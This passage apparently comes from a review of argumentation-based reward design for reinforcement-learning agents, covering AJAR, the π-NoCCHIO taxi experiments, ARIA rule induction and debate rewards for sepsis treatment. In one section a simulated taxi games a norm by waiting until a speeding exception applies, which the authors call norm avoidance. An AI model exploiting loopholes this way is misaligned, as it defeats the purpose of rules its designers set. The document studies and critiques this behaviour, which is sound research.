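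Chaput also did not compare the agents with ones that acted at random, which would have shown how much of the 0.9 came from learning. The chapter does not report what the agents did in physical terms, such as how much energy they bought or how unequal their comfort was. Chaput presents the work as a proof of concept, and for that reason left out the standard deep-learning baselines used earlier in the thesis and kept learning settings chosen for other reward functions.

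### Arguments compared with logic rules

The same chapter tests judges built on logic rules. Under one rule, buying up to 100 watts supports the local grid's autonomy and buying more undermines it. Each judge labels each of the six amounts in an action as moral, immoral or neutral. Its reward is the number of moral labels divided by the total number of moral and immoral labels. This is the "simple" formula again, with a reward of ½ if every label is neutral. The system then averages the judges' rewards.

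Agents with only the affordability judge or only the security-of-supply judge scored nearly 1. With only the inclusiveness judge, they scored about 0.5, which is hard to interpret because an action that no rule covers also scores 0.5. Grid size made no significant difference.

These scores are lower than the ones with arguments, but the two sets of judges also differed in their moral content and in the data they used. The argument-based judges could see every building's data, while the rule-based ones saw only what the learner saw. Knowing everyone's consumption lets a judge compare a household with the average, but it reduces privacy somewhat. Chaput didn't test both kinds of judges with the same moral content and data.

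Such a test would probably show no difference in learning. Which arguments stand depends only on which conditions are true, so any of these graphs can be rewritten as ordinary rules. In the worked example, buying a lot counts against the household unless its residents are comfortable and it either consumed no more than it should or had been short of energy. That rule would give the agent exactly the same rewards.

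Any advantage of the graph would therefore be for the people who write or read it. A designer can add an exception as a new node with an arrow, without rewriting a long condition. Chaput also suggests that lay people may find a graph easier to read than a list of rules. The thesis gives the example of Mycin, a rule-based medical program whose reasoning doctors found hard to follow even though it could display the rules it had used. The thesis did not test this with users.

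### Graded strength and lay readers

*ECIÉA*, a LIRIS project in Lyon running from 2026 to 2027, aims to involve people without AI expertise in designing argument-based rewards. The presentation *Vers l'explication du comportement d'agents IA éthiquement alignés* (Chaput, 2026) describes two stages.

The first stage would give arguments a graded strength. Under one common rule, an argument's strength is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and its attackers' strengths. In the worked example without "shortage", "excess" would have strength 1, "comfort" 0.5 and "bought" 0.67. If the judge added up strengths instead of counting arguments, the reward would be $1/(1+1.67)$, or about 0.38. Adding "shortage" would raise it to about 0.48, whereas under the original method it jumps from 1/3 to 1.

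The reward would change more gradually, but a good excuse would no longer excuse the household completely. This rule also wouldn't remove the thresholds. An agent that consumed 21% more than the average would still have the same "excess" argument against it as one that consumed 29% more. Distinguishing them would require giving the argument a starting weight that grew with the amount consumed.

The first stage also includes building the graphs more systematically, using methods from knowledge engineering. The new test environment is a simulated garden where agents plant and sell flowers. Selling a flower earns money, but the flower then stops cleaning the soil around it, and planting only the most effective species reduces biodiversity. Five of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals represent moral values, because their published definitions can substitute for a human expert. In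 January 2026, the garden still used ordinary numerical rewards.

The second stage, planned for 2027, is to explain the rewards through a dialogue and to design an experiment on whether non-specialists understand AJAR's judgements. The experiment could usefully ask participants to predict a reward as well as read a graph, because someone might follow every arrow correctly and still not expect one good reason to score the same as ten.

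## Stakeholder advisers that count rule violations

AJAR adds moral judgements to the task reward, so an agent can make up for bad conduct by doing its job well. π-NoCCHIO, the later system by Alcaraz, is meant for rules that allow no such trade-off, such as speed limits. The agent learns separately how many rules it can expect to break, and uses the reward only to choose between actions for which that number is equally low. A simulated taxi trained this way did its job without breaking any rules, but in one version it did so partly by waiting until the speed limit no longer applied to it.

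### Jiminy and norm-guided reinforcement learning

The rule-checking part comes from Jiminy, an adviser named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposed it for machines whose manufacturers, users and legal authorities may disagree about what the machine should do. Because these stakeholders can't discuss every decision in real time, Jiminy stores a model of each one, called an avatar, which derives that stakeholder's arguments from what the machine perceives. In one example, the avatars of a family, a manufacturer and the legal system supervise a smart home.

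Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) developed the design further in *The Jiminy Advisor*. Jiminy first checks whether the attacks between the arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms and expertise. If that also fails, it applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the situation.

Jiminy picks out the permissible actions before the machine acts and gets no feedback on the results. An action that looks permissible now can lead to a situation where every option breaks a rule. Norm-guided reinforcement learning avoids this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) had a supervisor evaluate the agent's actions and punish violations instead of restricting its choices. The agent can then learn which actions lead to violations later on. But someone has to write down all the norms and the rules that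 connect them to the facts, and Alcaraz finds the handling of conflicts between norms fairly minimal.

π-NoCCHIO combines Neufeld's learner with a simplified version of Jiminy's avatars. From AJAR it takes the training loop, in which a judge evaluates the situation after every action.

### How the judge finds a violation

Each norm is a prohibition or an obligation, often with a condition, such as "do not stop if you are on the road". The norm is itself an argument in a graph of its own. Exceptions attack it, and exceptions to the exceptions attack those. After each action, the judge does the following for every norm:

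1. It works out the relevant facts from the current state.
2. It collects the arguments that those facts activate in each avatar, together with their attacks.
3. It computes an extension, normally the grounded one.
4. It reports −1 if the norm is in the extension and the agent has not complied with it, and 0 otherwise.

Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous taxi that has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The avatars of the taxi company and the police supply these arguments about stopping:

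| Argument | Source | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| no-stopping: vehicles on the road must not stop | both | – |
| taxi: the vehicle is a taxi | company | no-stopping |
| off-duty: the taxi is not in service | company | taxi |
| parking: there is a car park with free spaces nearby | police | taxi |
| fast-road: this is a high-speed road | police | taxi |

The taxi is in service and the road is not a high-speed one, so "off-duty" and "fast-road" do not apply. Nothing attacks "parking", so it defeats "taxi", the only argument that attacks the norm. The norm stands, and the judge reports a violation. The speed limit is also in force, but a stationary taxi complies with it, so the total for this step is −1.

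When arguments from two stakeholders attack each other, a ranking of the stakeholders cancels the lower-ranked stakeholder's attack. If the norm's status is still undecided, the judge treats the norm as rejected and reports no violation. Unresolved disagreements therefore favour the agent, and a stakeholder who wants to relax a rule only needs to keep the norm undecided.

After training, the designers can remove the avatars, because the agent needs only its Q-values. A manufacturer might welcome this, since its avatar could contain trade secrets. After an accident, investigators could reconnect the avatars to see which norms applied at the time. They could then determine whether the agent broke a rule, but not why it expected the action to be a good one.

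### Violations first, then reward

The agent learns two sets of Q-values. $Q_R(s,a)$ estimates future reward, as usual, and $Q_V(s,a)$ estimates the sum of future violation signals. Since each violation counts as −1, the action with the highest $Q_V$ is the one with the fewest expected violations. The agent chooses in two stages:

$$A_V(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q_V(s,a), \qquad a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in A_V(s)} Q_R(s,a)$$

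The agent first keeps only the actions with the best $Q_V$, then picks from these one with the best $Q_R$. This is called lexicographic selection because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

In another of Alcaraz's examples, a customer is waiting at the roadside in a city, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. Stopping on the road would be a violation because there is a parking spot nearby.

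| Action | Expected reward $Q_R$ | Expected violations $Q_V$ |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 100 | −1 |
| drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The first stage eliminates both stopping and driving at 70 km/h. The second ranks 50 above 30 because the customer waits less. The taxi therefore drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h.

### Why not subtract a penalty?

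One could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation. With a penalty of 30, stopping would still score 70, more than the 60 for driving at 50 km/h. The penalty has to be more than 40 here, or more than 140 if the reward for stopping is raised from 100 to 200. If rewards have no upper limit, no fixed penalty is always enough. With separate Q-values, a higher reward can't make up for a violation. The size of the punishment also hardly matters, as Neufeld found too, because counting every violation as −10 instead of −1 leaves the same actions ranked highest.

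Alcaraz also considers multiplying the reward by zero after a violation, but rejects it. A negative reward would rise to zero, and a second violation would add no further penalty.

The separate count differs most from a penalty when a violation is unlikely. Alcaraz gives an example with three actions:

| Action | $Q_V$ | $Q_R$ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Lexicographic selection picks $a$. A summed reward would need a penalty of more than 25 per violation to pick $a$, because $c$ gains 5 points with only 0.2 expected violations. If $c$ had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, the penalty would have to exceed 5,000. Lexicographic selection rejects $c$ however small the chance is, which may be stricter than the designer wants. It can also reject a good action because of a slight error in the learned values.

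Alcaraz therefore proposes a second version with a tolerance margin, $\delta$. The first stage keeps every action whose $Q_V$ is within $\delta$ of the best. With $\delta = 0.3$, it keeps both $a$ and $c$, and the agent picks $c$ for its higher reward. An agent maximizing a summed reward with any penalty between 6.25 and 25 would also pick $c$. The full margin applies at every step, and the agent doesn't track how much of it has already been used. A margin of 1 doesn't limit the agent to one violation in total, since it could break another rule at the next step.

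Discounting violations also gives the agent a reason to postpone those it can't avoid. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation that is certain to happen 60 steps from now counts as only 0.55 of a violation. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations in tasks that end, but he lists a discount factor of 0.99 for his experiments and no separate value for violations.

Penalties can still work if someone chooses them systematically. Designers using a related method, normative restraining bolts, had to find the right penalties by trial and error (AIhub, *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, 2025). *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld et al., 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and has an algorithm choose the weights. This method has formal guarantees about minimising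 violations, which Alcaraz lists as future work for his own system. His objection is therefore strong against guessed penalties but weaker against penalties calculated for a particular task.

### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO on a 10×10 grid of road, pavement and walls. The taxi has to pick up one of two passengers and take that passenger to a building, which earns 100 points. It loses 1 point per move, or 0.5 if it drives fast, and 10 points for hitting a wall. One passenger is waiting on the road and the other is at a parking spot, where a pickup deducts an extra 5 points. An episode lasts at most 60 steps, which represent a day from morning to night.

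Three norms forbid the taxi from driving on the pavement, exceeding the speed limit or stopping on the road. The first has no exceptions. Outside cities, the taxi may speed when it is carrying a passenger in the evening, because it then counts as late. It may stop on the road while in service, unless there is parking nearby.

Alcaraz compared the strict agent with the tolerant one in four versions of this environment. Each agent trained for two million steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary laptop processor.

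| Version | What is different | Reward after training | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi-A | basic version | 77 (best possible without violations: 79) | none |
| Taxi-B | 50 points for a pick-up, and time costs nothing before it | 140.5 (best possible: 140.5) | none |
| Taxi-C | the speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | no final figure | none observed |
| Taxi-D | a small piece of pavement offers a short cut | higher for the tolerant agent | strict 0, tolerant 1 |

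The taxi in Taxi-A lost 2 points because it perceives time only in blocks of five steps. It couldn't tell exactly when its shift was about to begin, so it moved back a step instead of picking up its passenger. In Taxi-B, the taxi first found the passenger on the road, then learned that picking the passenger up there was a violation. Its average reward fell until it found the passenger at the parking spot.

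Taxi-C tests a feature that lets a person switch a norm on or off for the next step, whatever the avatars' arguments imply. During training, the speed limit had a 10% chance of applying even when the taxi was late, and the taxi learned to slow down when this happened. A hacker could misuse this feature, so Alcaraz suggests excluding the most sensitive norms from it. The feature can't be used to add a new norm, because the agent would not have trained with it.

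In Taxi-D, the tolerant agent had a margin of 1 and cut across the pavement, while the strict agent took the longer way round. (The thesis has the strict agent staying "on the pavement", which must be a slip.)

These results show that the learning method works on a small problem, but they don't test the main reasons for the design. Alcaraz didn't train an agent with a summed penalty, so there is no evidence that the separate count led to fewer violations. The stakeholders also argue very little. No graph has more than four arguments, and no two arguments attack each other, so the ranking of stakeholders was never used.

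The graphs could be much larger, since computing the grounded extension of one with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks took 6 milliseconds on average. The learning is harder to scale, because π-NoCCHIO uses plain Q-learning and Alcaraz has not tried it with neural networks. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) observe that most methods for teaching agents norms suit environments with a modest number of states. They adapted restraining bolts to deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network.

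### Extracting arguments from data

A manufacturer may be able to pay someone to write its avatar, but ordinary users probably lack the time and expertise to write their own. For them, Alcaraz proposes an algorithm called ARIA (Argumentative Rule Induction A-star), which builds an argument graph from records of past behaviour. Each record lists the facts of a situation and whether a particular action or outcome followed. ARIA searches these records for exceptions to a norm, but the norm has to come from elsewhere, for example from an existing method for detecting norms in data.

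ARIA divides numerical attributes into intervals, then turns each attribute-value pair in the data into a possible argument, such as "vehicle = taxi" or "parking = near". It adds a verdict argument, which stands for the action, and a default objection, which can attack only the verdict. A fact can count against the action by attacking the verdict, or in favour of it by attacking the default objection. To make a prediction, ARIA removes the arguments whose facts are absent and checks whether the verdict is in the grounded extension.

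The search starts with the verdict alone and adds one attack at a time. Suppose there are 100 records of vehicles, 30 of which stopped on the road:

- With only the verdict, the graph predicts that every vehicle stops, which gives 70 errors.
- Adding the default objection reverses every prediction and leaves 30 errors.
- Of the 35 taxis, 28 stopped. If "vehicle = taxi" attacks the default objection, the graph predicts that taxis stop and other vehicles don't. It is wrong about 7 taxis and 2 other vehicles.
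- If those 7 taxis, and none of the other 28, were near a car park, letting "parking = near" attack "vehicle = taxi" leaves only 2 errors.

ARIA has many attacks to choose from at each point, so it keeps a queue of candidate graphs and continues from the one with the fewest errors, or the fewest attacks if there is a tie. It abandons a branch if the latest attack did not change how well the graph predicts. It also rules out mutual attacks, which can leave the grounded extension empty.

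Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support-vector machine, a standard classification method whose reasoning is harder to follow. Each method trained on 70% of the data and was tested on the rest, and the table gives average accuracy over ten runs. One variant of ARIA can also use the absence of a fact as an argument, and another lets arguments support as well as attack each other.

| Data | Support-vector machine | ARIA | With absent facts | With support |
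|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 95.6% | 95.7% | – | 95.9% |
| Breast cancer | 95.1% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Heart disease | 57.8% | 79.3% | 78.7% | 70.7% |
| Iris flowers | 96.0% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 93.5% |
| Wine | 99.1% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 96.7% |
| Thyroid cancer | 93.5% | 94.3% | 93.1% | 97.0% |

ARIA's average accuracy is 91.5%, against 89.5% for the support-vector machine, but this lead comes entirely from the heart disease data. Without those data, the support-vector machine averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. The support-vector machine's 57.8% on heart disease is not much better than always giving the more common diagnosis, so it may have been set up incorrectly. ARIA's accuracy is still respectable for a method that produces a graph people can read.

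None of these six data sets is about norms. The closest test used 200 human judgements about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident, and ARIA reached 98.4% on it. In one dilemma, the car could save either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. The graph supported saving the two because they were crossing legally and both groups had the same number of children.

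Those grounds were two entries in the table of data. ARIA selects arguments from the attribute-value pairs it receives and can't compose a new reason. If the data don't record whether the five people could see the traffic light, no argument about the light can appear in the graph. ARIA determines which arguments attack which, whereas experts supplied the attacks for the programs that learned to rank soccer arguments. But it chooses an attack because the attack improves predictions, whether or not a person would find the objection convincing. If most drivers in the data speed on empty roads at night, "time = night" will look like an exception to the speed limit, even if nobody would defend it as one.

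Alcaraz tested ARIA and the taxi separately, and people wrote all the arguments about the taxi. He describes an end-to-end pipeline, but no agent has yet learned from arguments that ARIA extracted. For future work, he suggests having language models conduct the debate between stakeholders, which could bring in arguments nobody thought of in advance. A formal record of the debate would let people check the reasoning.

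### Agents that switch a norm off

In Taxi-B, the trained taxi waited until evening, when it would count as late and could drive fast, instead of hurrying to its passenger. In *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues call this norm avoidance, meaning that the agent follows the letter of a norm but uses a loophole to get round its purpose. The taxi could not add an argument to the avatars, but it could make an existing one apply by waiting.

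The taxi gained only 4.5 points by waiting for evening, which begins 15 steps into the episode. Its 140.5 points consist of 45 for the pick-up and 100 for the delivery, minus 4.5 for nine fast moves. At normal speed, it would have lost 9 points for those moves. Alcaraz also gives 140.5 as the best possible reward without violations. All other point values in Taxi-B are whole numbers, so the half point can only come from fast moves, and this benchmark therefore already includes the gain from the loophole.

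People avoid norms too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some adopted dogs partly because dog owners could go outside. Alcaraz notes that a law against this would also stop people who simply wanted a dog. He argues that artificial agents have no such rights, so designers can hold them to a higher standard. He also doubts that writing norms more carefully would be enough, because designers have often overlooked flaws in their systems.

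Under his definition, breaking the letter of a norm while an exception applies is acceptable in two situations. In the first, something other than the agent caused the exception, and the agent has no way of reaching its goal that complies with the norm. In the second, the agent caused the exception while legitimately pursuing another goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise. (As printed, the definition requires both conditions at once, but his test cases treat either one as sufficient.)

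To apply this, the agent learns further Q-values, including one for how likely each norm is to be switched off. The agent is responsible for an exception if it could have chosen an action that made the exception less likely. For example, a tram that lingers at a stop is responsible for being late, but a car is not responsible for a road that was already blocked. Alcaraz proposes three versions, each of which puts several goals in order and applies lexicographic selection:

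- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions that the agent caused, and then maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two goals before reward: reaching as many of the task's objectives as possible, and then minimising non-compliance of any kind.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C, but excuses an exception that the agent caused while pursuing another objective by compliant means.

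He tested them on six small problems and compared them with an agent that only maximised reward.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The road is blocked and there is no detour | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The road is blocked but there is a detour | take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A building may buy energy only if it has used too little | don't use too little on purpose | no | yes | yes | yes |
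| The same, but it used too little because it shared energy with neighbours | share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but many people are waiting at this stop | wait, then shorten the next stop | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lex-O was the only version to get all six right, but its lead over Lex-C depends on the energy-sharing case. Alcaraz concedes that people may disagree about the correct behaviour there, in which case Lex-C would be the better choice. Lex-O also doesn't distinguish between sharing energy to help the neighbours and sharing it to get permission to buy. It only checks that sharing is on the designer's list of objectives, so a broad list could create new loopholes.

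The table leaves out the most useful comparison, an agent that minimises violations and then maximises reward, like the strict taxi. That agent would have avoided outright violations but would still have used too little energy on purpose and made the tram late. The six problems also involve no chance. In a less predictable environment, almost any action could slightly change the probability of an exception, and under the test the agent would be responsible for even the smallest avoidable increase. Alcaraz did not try the three versions in Taxi-B, where he had noticed the problem, and the versions don't cover agents that switch off each other's norms.

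## A debate over patient data as the reward for treatment decisions

In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) train two agents to debate how to treat a patient in intensive care. The agents take turns revealing items from the patient's data, and a judge decides which treatment those items support better. The judge sees only the revealed items, whereas the judges in AJAR and π-NoCCHIO consider every argument whose conditions hold. The verdict becomes part of the reward for a program that learns to prescribe treatments. The agents learned to choose evidence that an opponent could rarely overturn, but there is little evidence that the resulting prescriptions would benefit patients.

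### Learning to prescribe from past records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which an infection leads to organ failure. Besides treating the infection, doctors give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sukovic and Radanovic took the records of 18,585 patients from MIMIC-III, an open-access database of intensive-care stays, and divided each stay into four-hour steps. The state at each step has 44 features, such as heart rate, temperature, age and weight. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible treatments. The average stay lasted 13 steps, and just over 6% of the patients died.

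The ordinary reward, which the paper calls the environment reward, is 15 points if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller penalties during treatment when organ failure or blood lactate gets worse. The baseline is a policy trained on this reward alone.

Such policies can be hard to defend. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained one on similar data and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway, so the algorithm estimated that an option doctors had rarely tried might work better. A doctor asked to approve such a recommendation would want to know what in the patient's data supports it. Listing all 44 features would be a complete answer but hard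 to take in. Sukovic and Radanovic therefore look for evidence that is true, short and hard to overturn with further facts about the same patient.

### The debate game

One debater argues for the learner's treatment, $a$, and the other for the baseline's treatment, $b$. Both can see the whole state. They take turns revealing the value of one feature, without repeats, until the judge has six of the 44, three from each side. The judge, a neural network, then gives each treatment a score, $J$, based on those six values. The first debater's result is

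$$u = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } J(a) > J(b) \\ 0 & \text{if } J(a) = J(b) \\ -1 & \text{if } J(a) < J(b) \end{cases}$$

and the second debater's is the opposite. The value of the game is the result when both debaters choose their evidence as well as possible. The debate reward, $r^d$, is 5 times this value, which in practice means 5 times the result that the trained debaters reach. The learner's reward at each step mixes it with the environment reward, $r^e$:

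$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r^e + \lambda\,r^d$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.25, a treatment that wins its debate at a step with an environment reward of −0.4 receives a reward of $0.75 \times (-0.4) + 0.25 \times 5 = 0.95$. With $\lambda = 0$ the learner is the same as the baseline, and with $\lambda = 1$ it ignores the environment reward, including whether the patient survives.

The game has no attack relation of Dung's kind. One feature counters another only by changing the judge's scores.

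### A short debate with numbers

Suppose the data have only four features and each debater reveals one. The learner proposes more fluid and the baseline proposes a vasopressor. The patient has low blood pressure, high lactate, a high fluid balance (the body has already retained a lot of fluid) and poor oxygen levels. The table gives the judge's score for fluid minus its score for the vasopressor, for each pair of features the debaters might reveal.

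| Features revealed | Margin for fluid |
|---|---|
| blood pressure and lactate | +4 |
| blood pressure and oxygen | +2 |
| lactate and fluid balance | +1 |
| lactate and oxygen | +1 |
| blood pressure and fluid balance | −1 |
| fluid balance and oxygen | −3 |

The debater for fluid goes first. If it opens with lactate, it wins by at least 1 whatever the opponent replies. Blood pressure looks like the best opening because it appears in the top two rows, but the opponent can answer it with the fluid balance and win by 1. The value of the game is therefore +1, and the debate reward is 5. A debater that had only practised alone would probably have opened with blood pressure.

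The order of play can also matter. If lactate and oxygen together gave −1, the debater for fluid would lose with any opening if it went first, but would have a winning reply to every opening if it went second. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, prove that going second is never a disadvantage in debates of this kind. Sukovic and Radanovic choose the first speaker at random and state that this affects only the order of the evidence, but in a case like this one the random choice would decide the reward.

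### Training the judge and the debaters

Sukovic and Radanovic trained the judge on a large set of synthetic preferences between treatments. For every step in the records, they paired the clinician's treatment with one chosen at random from the other 24, and labelled the clinician's as better.

During training, the judge receives six random features of the patient and learns scores that fit the labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It also receives a list of which features are visible, so that it can tell a hidden value from a measurement of zero. On new patients, it picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time with six random features and about 59% with four. Some of this success may not depend on the evidence, since a judge could beat chance by always favouring the treatments that clinicians give most often. Sukovic and Radanovic don't report a test with no features visible, which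 would have measured this effect.

Each debater is a neural network that receives the full state, the treatment to argue for and a list of the features already revealed. It then picks the next feature. Sukovic and Radanovic trained debaters in three ways:

- **Self-play:** the debater argues against a frozen copy of itself. The program updates the copy every 100,000 training steps and repeats this 500 times.
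- **A strengthened opponent:** the opponent is a separate network. In each of 500 rounds, the debater trains for 4,000 steps, and the opponent then trains for 100,000 steps to beat it. This forces the debater to find evidence that holds up against a specialist.
- **Alone:** the debater earns reward for choosing features that raise the judge's score for its treatment, and nobody answers.

The prescribing learner can't experiment on patients, so it learns from recorded treatments with a neural-network version of Q-learning. As a result, the debates also rely on recorded data. Sukovic and Radanovic describe taking both treatments from the preference data, so each debate compares the clinician's treatment with a random alternative rather than the learner's current choice with the baseline's. A recorded treatment earns 5 points whenever the clinician's side wins, so the debate reward is mostly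 a bonus for choosing what clinicians chose.

That could still be useful. It would discourage the strange recommendations for very sick patients, and Gottesman and colleagues themselves advise keeping learned policies close to what physicians do.

### Evidence that survives an opponent

The main test of the debaters used 1,000 pairs of treatments. The table shows how often the judge picked the clinician's treatment, first without an adversary and then with one.

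| Source of the evidence | No adversary | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 65% | – |
| SHAP | about 70% | – |
| Debater trained alone | nearly 90% | 38% |
| Debater trained by self-play | nearly 90% | about 85% |
| Debater trained against a strengthened opponent | nearly 90% | about 85% |

The figures of nearly 90% are less impressive than they look, because the debaters already had the right answer, the clinician's treatment, and only had to choose evidence that would persuade the judge of it. Debaters this persuasive might do almost as well when arguing for a wrong answer.

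The last column is the better test. It shows how each debater did against an adversary that Sukovic and Radanovic trained to make the judge choose the other treatment, with each side supplying three of the six features. Against one debater trained alone, the adversary succeeded so often that the judge did worse than chance. That debater had to reveal all three of its features before the adversary answered, while the others took turns. But this handicap doesn't explain the result, since another debater trained alone took turns and did even worse. Training against an opponent evidently helps, and the two ways of doing it worked about equally well.

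The result resembles one from Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), where debaters revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit and raised a judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debates over four patient features instead of six followed the same pattern. When Sukovic and Radanovic rewarded the debaters for the size of the judge's preference, and not just for winning, the evidence was slightly less robust.

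There are two reasons for caution about the 85%. The adversaries used smaller networks than the debaters, and a stronger adversary might win more often. The comparisons may also have been easy, because a random alternative is often a very different dose from the clinician's, while doctors are more likely to disagree about neighbouring doses. Sukovic and Radanovic also trained a judge on pairs at most one level apart for each drug, which they describe as the hardest kind. It performed roughly as well as the original judge, but they tested it only with random evidence, not with debaters.

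SHAP is a standard method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a program's output. Here the judge saw the six features that had contributed most to the prescribing policy's decision. The comparison favours the debaters because they had trained to persuade this judge. SHAP is meant to show what influenced the decision, but the debaters are separate networks with no access to how the policy reached it, so the six facts they reveal may have played no part in it. In ORLA, by contrast, the arguments that explain a soccer player's action are the ones that produced it.

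### How much weight to give the debate

The value of $\lambda$ is a poor guide to how much the debate influences the learner, because the difference in reward between survival and death counts once per patient, while the learner receives a debate reward at every step. The table compares the two for an average stay of 13 steps, ignoring discounting and the smaller penalties. The last column shows the share of decisions in which the learner chose the same treatment as the baseline.

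| $\lambda$ | Survival instead of death | Winning instead of losing all 13 debates | Same treatment as the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22.5 points | 32.5 points | 49% |
| 0.5 | 15 points | 65 points | 40% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 points | 97.5 points | 36% |
| 1 | 0 points | 130 points | 35% |

Even at $\lambda = 0.25$, the rewards from the debates can outweigh the reward for whether the patient survives. This may be why the learner already differed from the baseline in half of its decisions at that setting, and why the last two rows are so similar. The program also limits Q-values to between about −20 and 20. At $\lambda = 1$, the rewards from five debate wins in a row would exceed that limit, so the learner can hardly account for consequences further ahead.

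Where the two policies differed, the judge preferred the learner's treatment more often as $\lambda$ rose. Sukovic and Radanovic describe a trade-off between justifiability and performance (estimated patient outcomes), and advise designers to choose $\lambda$ carefully. They found that performance fell only slightly. According to the slides for *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, a moderate share of debate reward was enough to make the judge strongly prefer the learner's choices. Even the policy trained only on debates remained competitive.

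They then replaced the debate with a judge that saw all 44 features. The resulting policies agreed with the clinicians' preferences about as often as those trained on debates. Their estimated outcomes were also similar, although the policies trained with the full-information judge had an advantage that grew with $\lambda$. Six well-chosen features therefore provided most of the useful information, which is the paper's best evidence that debate could reduce how much a human judge has to read.

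### Estimating survival from past records

Nobody treated a patient according to these policies. Sukovic and Radanovic estimated performance from the records by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembles what the new policy would have prescribed. A patient's weight is the product, over all steps, of the policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment divided by the doctors' probability of choosing it. If the doctors had a 50% chance of choosing each recorded treatment and the policy was certain to choose it, the weight after 13 steps would be $2^{13}$, or 8,192. If the policy would never have chosen one of those treatments, the weight would be 0.

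A few patients can therefore determine the whole estimate. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, an average of only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero, and their stays were much shorter than usual. One version of the method gave the highest score to a policy of never treating anyone. Only patients whom doctors had given no fluids or vasopressors counted towards that policy's score, and they were less ill to begin with.

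Sukovic and Radanovic's test set has about 2,800 patients. If the same share of them counted, the estimate would be based on about 18 patients, of whom one would be expected to die. The paper doesn't report the actual number. It gives the variation between five training runs, but that doesn't measure the uncertainty from having so few patients.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) evaluated learned policies on 18,377 stays from the same database, scoring each survivor as 100 and each death as 0. The clinicians averaged 94.09, so even a policy that saved everyone could gain only about 6 points. The estimates for learned policies were close to 100 when they were based on few patients, and fell as more patients were counted. Because ordinary and perfect care score so close together, a finding that debate rewards hardly reduce performance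 is weak evidence, since the method might not have detected a harmful policy.

The paper's other evidence about patients is a set of graphs of mortality against the gap between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the doctor gave. Mortality is lowest where the gap is near zero, which Sukovic and Radanovic take as a sign that the policies may be valid. But Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that picked treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest ones doctors give, so the gap mainly measures how much the doctor gave. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often.

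### When the clinician is always right

The made-up preferences assume that a human judge would always side with the clinician who treated the patient, but real clinicians don't agree that much. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 intensive-care physicians prescribed widely varying doses for the same simulated sepsis patients, even though they had identical information. The best doses for an individual patient are still unknown. Many of the labels would have favoured a different treatment if a different doctor had been on duty.

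Under this assumption, the most justifiable policy copies the records, including their mistakes. It can't outperform the doctors, although improving on current care is a main reason to use reinforcement learning here. A program could have created much the same incentive without debate by giving the learner extra reward for matching the recorded treatment, but Sukovic and Radanovic did not try this. Debate would be worthwhile when the preferences come from people, who could read six numbers more easily than 44, but no person judged a debate in these experiments.

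Evidence that changes a network's output may not persuade a doctor. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for sepsis patients. A suggestion from an AI system shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour, compared with 85 ml per hour when the system also listed the features that most influenced its suggestion. Several doctors commented that those features didn't seem physiologically plausible. Evidence chosen by debaters might be more persuasive than such a list, but that would need to be tested with doctors.

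A doctor's verdict may not fit the judge's format either. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Levin, 2023), the 24 clinicians studied often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. The judge in the debate gives a single score to a combination of two doses, so it cannot approve the fluid and refuse the vasopressor.

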